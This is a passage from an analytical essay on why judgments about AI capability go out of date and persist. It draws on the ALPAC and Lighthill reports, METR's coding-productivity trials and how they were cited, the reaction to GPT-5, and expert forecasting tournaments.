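Other complaints of decline are bound to be mistaken, because even a system that never changes will produce some. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of tasks right, and a million people each give it 20 tasks in a week. About 43,000 of them will see at least five failures instead of the expected two, and to them the chatbot may seem to have got much worse.

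If a bug affects 5% of requests and the chatbot gets only half of those right, its overall success rate falls 2 points to 88%, and the number of people who see five or more failures rises to about 83,000. Complaints roughly double, which a company should notice, but about half the people complaining would have had a bad week without the bug. A company that tests only a few hundred tasks could miss the drop. When users report a decline that tests don't find, the tests may be too small or the users may have been unlucky, and one user's experience isn't enough to tell which.

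### Old habits with new pictures

Some outdated beliefs about AI are rules for checking its work. Early image generators often drew hands with too many fingers, so people learned to look at the hands to tell whether a picture was real. Newer generators make this mistake far less often.

Suppose half the pictures a woman sees are AI-generated. The old generators got the hands wrong in 50% of pictures, and the new ones get them wrong in 3%. Hands also look wrong in 2% of real photographs because of blur or an awkward angle.

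| | Old generators | New generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands look wrong: chance the picture is generated | 96% | 60% |
| Hands look right: chance the picture is generated | 34% | 50% |

Good hands used to be a fair reason to believe a picture was real. With the new generators, a viewer who sees good hands is left at 50%, the same as her guess before looking. Bad hands are still some evidence of a fake, but a viewer relying on them would now flag almost as many real photographs as fakes.

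Someone who thinks AI-generated pictures always have bad hands won't learn otherwise from her own experience. If she sees 100 of them, she might catch three, all with bad hands, and take the other 97 for photographs. Every fake she knows about had bad hands, so it seems to her that the rule has never failed.

A student who learned that chatbots invent references may check that each cited article exists. That was a good test when invented references were the usual fault. But if a newer chatbot links to real articles and sometimes misreports their findings, its answers can pass her test and still be wrong.

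People surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and preferred guidance on checking the results. Specific advice is more useful, but it goes out of date when the systems change, and people may keep following it long afterward.

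## Early verdicts in policy and expert forecasting

Surveys rarely record when people formed their opinion of AI, but officials and experts often put theirs in writing, with a date. Researchers can then check whether a verdict fitted the evidence at the time, what happened afterwards, and how long people kept repeating it.

### Machine translation in 1966

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had picked the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought machine translation might be achieved in important fields within three to five years. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over the next decade.

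In April 1964 the president of the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results of machine translation research. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as producing useful text by computer, with no human translator or editor. The committee wrote that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text by that standard, and that "none is in immediate prospect". Nelson (1967) quoted this forecast in *Science*. When the Georgetown project tried to produce usable translations in 1962, it had to hire people to correct the computer's output, and the whole process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

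The committee was right about the systems of its day, but it considered only the needs of American agencies, mostly help with reading Russian science, and it set a strict standard. Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, reexamined the report's wording thirty years later. According to his summary, reposted by the translation company Pangeanic, the committee admitted that it could not assess the difficulty and cost of having people correct machine output. Machine translation first became useful with this kind of human correction.

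Funding for machine translation in the United States fell sharply, although the committee had recommended supporting basic research on language and computer aids for translators. It is less clear how much of the fall the report caused. Nelson named only three American institutions with projects still running in 1967 (the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA). He wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose" and that the report was likely to finish what disappointment had begun. Hutchins thought the report's impact was somewhat exaggerated, since a few projects continued, including one at Wayne State University.

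Users revised the verdict before American research funders did. The US Air Force began using the Systran translation system in 1970, and the European Commission bought a version in 1976. From 1977, a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins, which were a narrow enough subject for the methods of the time. The American government did not fund machine translation research on a large scale again until the early 1990s, about 25 years after the report.

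The committee limited its claim to the "immediate prospect". The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel set no such limit in 1960, when he considered the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator knows that this pen is a child's enclosure, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to know this, and called that idea "utterly chimerical". His argument explained the failures of 1960 very well, but he applied it to machines in general, like a chatbot user who decides that a program that only predicts words can't know what is true. Today's language models interpret the sentence correctly, having learned something like that encyclopedia from their training text.

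### Lighthill's two months

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outside opinion of AI. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council wanted help deciding which funding requests to grant. Lighthill was new to the subject, and his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, is an unusually well-documented first impression of AI by an official adviser. In the preface, he undertook only to describe how the field looked "to a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers.

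Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He thought well of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, and badly of the work on robots that was supposed to connect them. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows much faster than the problem does. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 sequences, and eight moves ahead means about 656 billion. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. Lighthill correctly observed that after 25 years of effort the best chess programs played like good club amateurs and that masters beat them easily.

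McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had given AI its name, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. He also objected that Lighthill's three-part division of the field left out the study of intelligence itself, apart from brains or factories, which many researchers were pursuing. But he agreed that the field had faults, including papers that announced a new feat without explaining what made it possible. The council published the survey with its critics' answers in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), so the officials who read it also had the objections.

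The council then cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which had £350 million for computing research, including AI. The government was mainly responding to Japan's plan for a new generation of intelligent computers and had not reassessed Lighthill's evidence.

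Lighthill's impression therefore shaped policy for about ten years, but he may not have changed many minds, because a research council that asks an outsider whether a field deserves funding presumably already has doubts.

### Nineteen percent slower

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from large projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists had forecast that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning experts had forecast 38%, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

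The paper's title dates the result to "early-2025 AI". In August 2025 the researchers started a second experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. The table shows how much longer or shorter tasks took when developers could use AI, using figures from METR (2026).

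| Developers | Tools | Change in time | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 original | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer intervals rules out a small slowdown. The change between the experiments is better supported. Among returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it was 0.82, against 1.19 in the first trial. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones and the two experiments are treated as independent, the drop is about 2.3 times its standard error, which chance alone would seldom produce. (The ten who came back may differ from the six who didn't.)

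METR thought AI probably saved more time than it had estimated, because its study was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Suppose every task takes an hour by hand, and AI shortens half of them to 15 minutes and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 38%. If a developer withholds half the tasks that AI would shorten, researchers will measure a saving of 25%, however carefully they randomise the tasks she submits.

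METR called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" and began redesigning the study. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the same data to estimate a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers about how much more value they produced with AI, but its own trial had shown that such self-reports can be unreliable.

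METR's first figure, which showed a slowdown, kept circulating. Rogelberg (2026) reported it in *Fortune* on 5 January, in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, when it was still METR's latest published result. By April, *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) had criticized people for using the trial to argue against tools quite unlike those it had measured.

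On 11 June, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, submitted written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026). He cited the 19% slowdown as making clear that "AI has real limits", especially for the most skilled workers. He pointed out that the trial was small but didn't mention the follow-up, by then more than three months old. He did cite newer evidence on legal work, where a finished trial was available, and traced how AI's effect had changed between a 2023 trial with GPT-4 and one published in April 2026.

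In July, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) contrasted METR's slowdown result, which it called "more recent evidence", with older, more favourable trials. The same month, the Chinese news site Sina presented the trial as new in *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), a year after METR had published it. In September, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) did better by tying the slowdown figure to the AI of 2025, but an October paper, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), gave the figure without a date.

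These examples can't show what share of writers missed the update. One writer who missed it remembered the original result as having been "all over the place" and came across the February post only months later (Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Some readers made the opposite mistake. According to Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, posts were claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, the estimate METR had told people not to rely on.

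A correction is hard to pass on when the new number is unreliable and the old one is probably out of date. Someone writing a literature review needs a result to cite, and the 2025 trial remained METR's only finished experiment on the question. Citing it as a finding about early 2025 is accurate, but using it to describe current tools is a mistake.

People who doubt that AI has transformed software may still be partly right, for a different reason. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry over to how much software the companies produced. Code review held back a good part of the benefit from agents, because colleagues took longer and sent back more of the work. A manager who believes AI hasn't sped up her releases could be correct in 2026,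 even if she formed the belief by reading about the 2025 trial.

### The week after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to predictions that one company's model would start improving itself and leave all the others behind.

Sacks's post did not quite say that progress was slowing, though it is often remembered as an official declaration that it was. His evidence was that the leading models had similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another. He wrote that "None of this is to gainsay the progress", according to the text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Sriram Krishnan, another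 White House adviser on AI, went further. He called the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

Some of GPT-5's results supported people who were disappointed in it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, it did about as well as OpenAI's earlier models on several coding tests and much worse than a rival, Grok 4, on a set of puzzles that people find easy. But it set a record on METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete, succeeding half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes.

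Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* blamed the reaction on people comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old instead of with GPT-4, which had come out 29 months before. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, and some company releases a leading model every two months, each release will be only about 22% better than the last. That looks like a plateau to anyone expecting a leap, though the total improvement over 28 months is sixteenfold. Product names made matters worse, because OpenAI had not used the name GPT-5 for o3, a strong reasoning model it had already released, or for an unreleased model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

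Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would pick up the slowdown story and feel less need to prepare. Sacks's later statements don't show him revising his view of the risk. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, and that he equated calls for stronger safety measures with giving up the race. He had opposed the same people in August, when he argued that things were going well rather than that his critics were dangerous.

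This consistency makes it unlikely that Sacks formed his opinion because of GPT-5. The administration had chosen a deregulatory approach to AI in January 2025, before the model existed. The disappointing launch gave him a good argument for a position he already held, and he would probably have held it even if the launch had gone well.

### Forecasts that someone can score

Forecasts with a number and a deadline, unlike public statements, leave no room to argue about what the speaker meant, and several hundred people have made such forecasts about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament for experts on catastrophic risks and for superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting many kinds of events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the institute published in September 2025, compares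 some of their predictions with what happened.

The superforecasters and the experts in each field both underestimated AI. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to AI progressing as fast as it did, and the experts gave 24.6%. These averages cover three benchmarks (tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. For the Olympiad alone, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

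One miss of this size should change a careful observer's view considerably. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague who expects fast progress is a better forecaster than she is. She gave the actual result a probability of 10%, and her colleague gave it 50%. That result should raise her estimate that the colleague is better to 36%, and a second, independent result of the same kind should raise it to 74%. The four AI results were not independent, since the same advances in training helped with all of them, so they justify a smaller revision than four independent misses would.

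Forecasters don't seem to have revised their predictions enough. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical predictions over three years. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the panel's median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark were again low, soon after the institute reported that earlier forecasts of this kind had been too low. The forecasts varied widely, though, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of those problems by 2030.

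The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) describes the first round in which the panel returned to a question it had answered in the summer of 2025. Repeated surveys like this are much better than an archive of speeches for studying old opinions, because the same people answer the same question and researchers know when they last considered it.

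Readers can still misjudge what the panel believes. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, which can differ from the probability that experts give to rapid progress. If everybody is 70% sure that progress will be moderate, they may all expect nearly 100% of the panel to choose "moderate". The institute corrected the report after a critic pointed this out.

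People who work with the systems every day can revise their views much faster. In October 2025, Karpathy called the enthusiasm for coding agents exaggerated. By late January 2026, he was writing that programming had gone through a "phase shift". Because he was using the agents himself, he did not wait for a trial or a new survey.

Experts have also expected too much of AI. The economists and machine-learning experts in METR's trial forecast time savings of nearly 40%, but the work took longer with AI. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that about 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. According to *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026), Frey has since conceded that their timeline was too aggressive. The 1954 predictions about translation were also too hopeful. In this small set of cases, experts tended to expect AI to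 pass a given test later than it did, and to expect passing it to matter at work sooner than it did. Benchmark scores come closer to measuring capability, while results at work also depend on reliability and on everything around the system, such as who reviews the code.

### Favourable verdicts that lasted

Before the METR trial, developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They had months of direct experience, but each of them did any given task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. They lacked feedback, like the students who discussed quiz questions with a chatbot and never learned the answers.

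Governments can keep trusting an estimate because they haven't detected its errors, as readers can with a chatbot's summary. British ministers have repeated estimates that digital technology and AI could bring savings and productivity benefits of up to £45 billion a year in public services. These estimates informed the 2025 Spending Review, according to Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that such claims were shaping policy and spending without robust evidence. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reported that the institute had found "recurring weaknesses" in how the public sector gathers this evidence. The £45 billion estimate may turn out to be right, but if departments don't measure what they save, a wrong estimate will last as long as a right one.

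Hazan cites a survey of about 6,000 company executives in four countries, published in February 2026. More than 80% reported no change in productivity over three years, yet the share of their firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in about a year. The executives' enthusiasm may have outlasted the evidence for it. Hazan prefers the explanation that a technology of this kind raises productivity only after firms have reorganised around it. Factories had electric motors from the 1880s, but national productivity showed little gain until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories to suit them. On that view, three disappointing years are weak evidence against AI, and the executives are right to keep adopting it. But unless someone fixes in advance how long to wait, the same explanation would also excuse a technology that never raised productivity.

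Hazan's brief itself relies on older evidence. Its claim that AI produces gains of 14% to 40% on individual tasks draws on experiments that include one with customer-support agents whose AI assistant predated ChatGPT, one with consultants who used GPT-4, and one from 2023 with an early version of ChatGPT. The May 2026 brief describes these results in the present tense, as what AI does for workers. The estimates might be too low because the tools have improved, or too high because researchers perhaps tried the easiest tasks first.

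### Why an old verdict stays in force

An institution can keep to an old judgement after everyone in it has changed their mind, or even if no one there ever believed it much. The judgement may then look like a lasting first impression when it isn't one.

When a government stops funding a field, the country's researchers produce fewer results that could prove the decision wrong, which is the hot stove effect on a national scale. The correction then has to come from elsewhere. In machine translation it came partly from Canada, Europe and Japan, and in British AI it came from fear of Japanese competition. Similarly, a person who has given up on chatbots depends on colleagues who still use them to learn whether they have improved.

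Laws also preserve the views legislators held when they passed them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. That number reflects the largest models that existed during the negotiations. A smaller model trained by better methods can now be more capable than those were and still fall below the threshold. The legislators foresaw this and let the European Commission change the number without a new law. If the Commission leaves it unchanged for years, officials might have an outdated view of AI, or they might want to avoid reopening a fight with the companies it affects.

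Some verdicts reflect a person's interests more than their first impressions, and Sacks's probably does. Companies selling AI and researchers who need grants to study its dangers have the opposite interest. One check is whether a person's opinion of what AI can do has ever moved against the policy they favour. Karpathy's move from scepticism to enthusiasm might pass that check, although he also has a professional stake in the field.

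Caution after earlier hype can be reasonable too. By 1966 American agencies had paid for ten years of work on the strength of a staged demonstration and a forecast of three to five years. They had good reason to discount the next promise, just as a chatbot user should give little weight to a company's claim that its new model is better. But doubt about promises shouldn't extend to results. By the late 1970s Météo was translating real weather bulletins every day, and a funder could have checked its output without trusting anyone's forecast.

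None of these cases shows what an official would have thought after seeing a better system first. Lighthill read about the AI of 1972, and no comparable reviewer started from the AI of 1980, so the effect of his first impression can't be separated from that of the evidence he had or the wishes of the council that hired him. The documents show that a judgement lasted and how much the facts had changed by then. To learn whether early impressions are part of the reason judgements last, researchers could add legislators and their staff to a panel like the Forecasting Research Institute's, record when each person last used an AI system, and see whose forecasts change after a demonstration of a current one.

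Officials can guard against outdated verdicts before that research is done. Rinehart's testimony recommends that Congress prepare for several possible futures, including one where AI spreads slowly and mostly helps workers and one where it puts sharp pressure on entry-level jobs. Congress should also track indicators that would show which future is arriving. A committee that did this would face less risk in relying on a 2025 trial in the summer of 2026, because it would already have a plan in case the trial was out of date.
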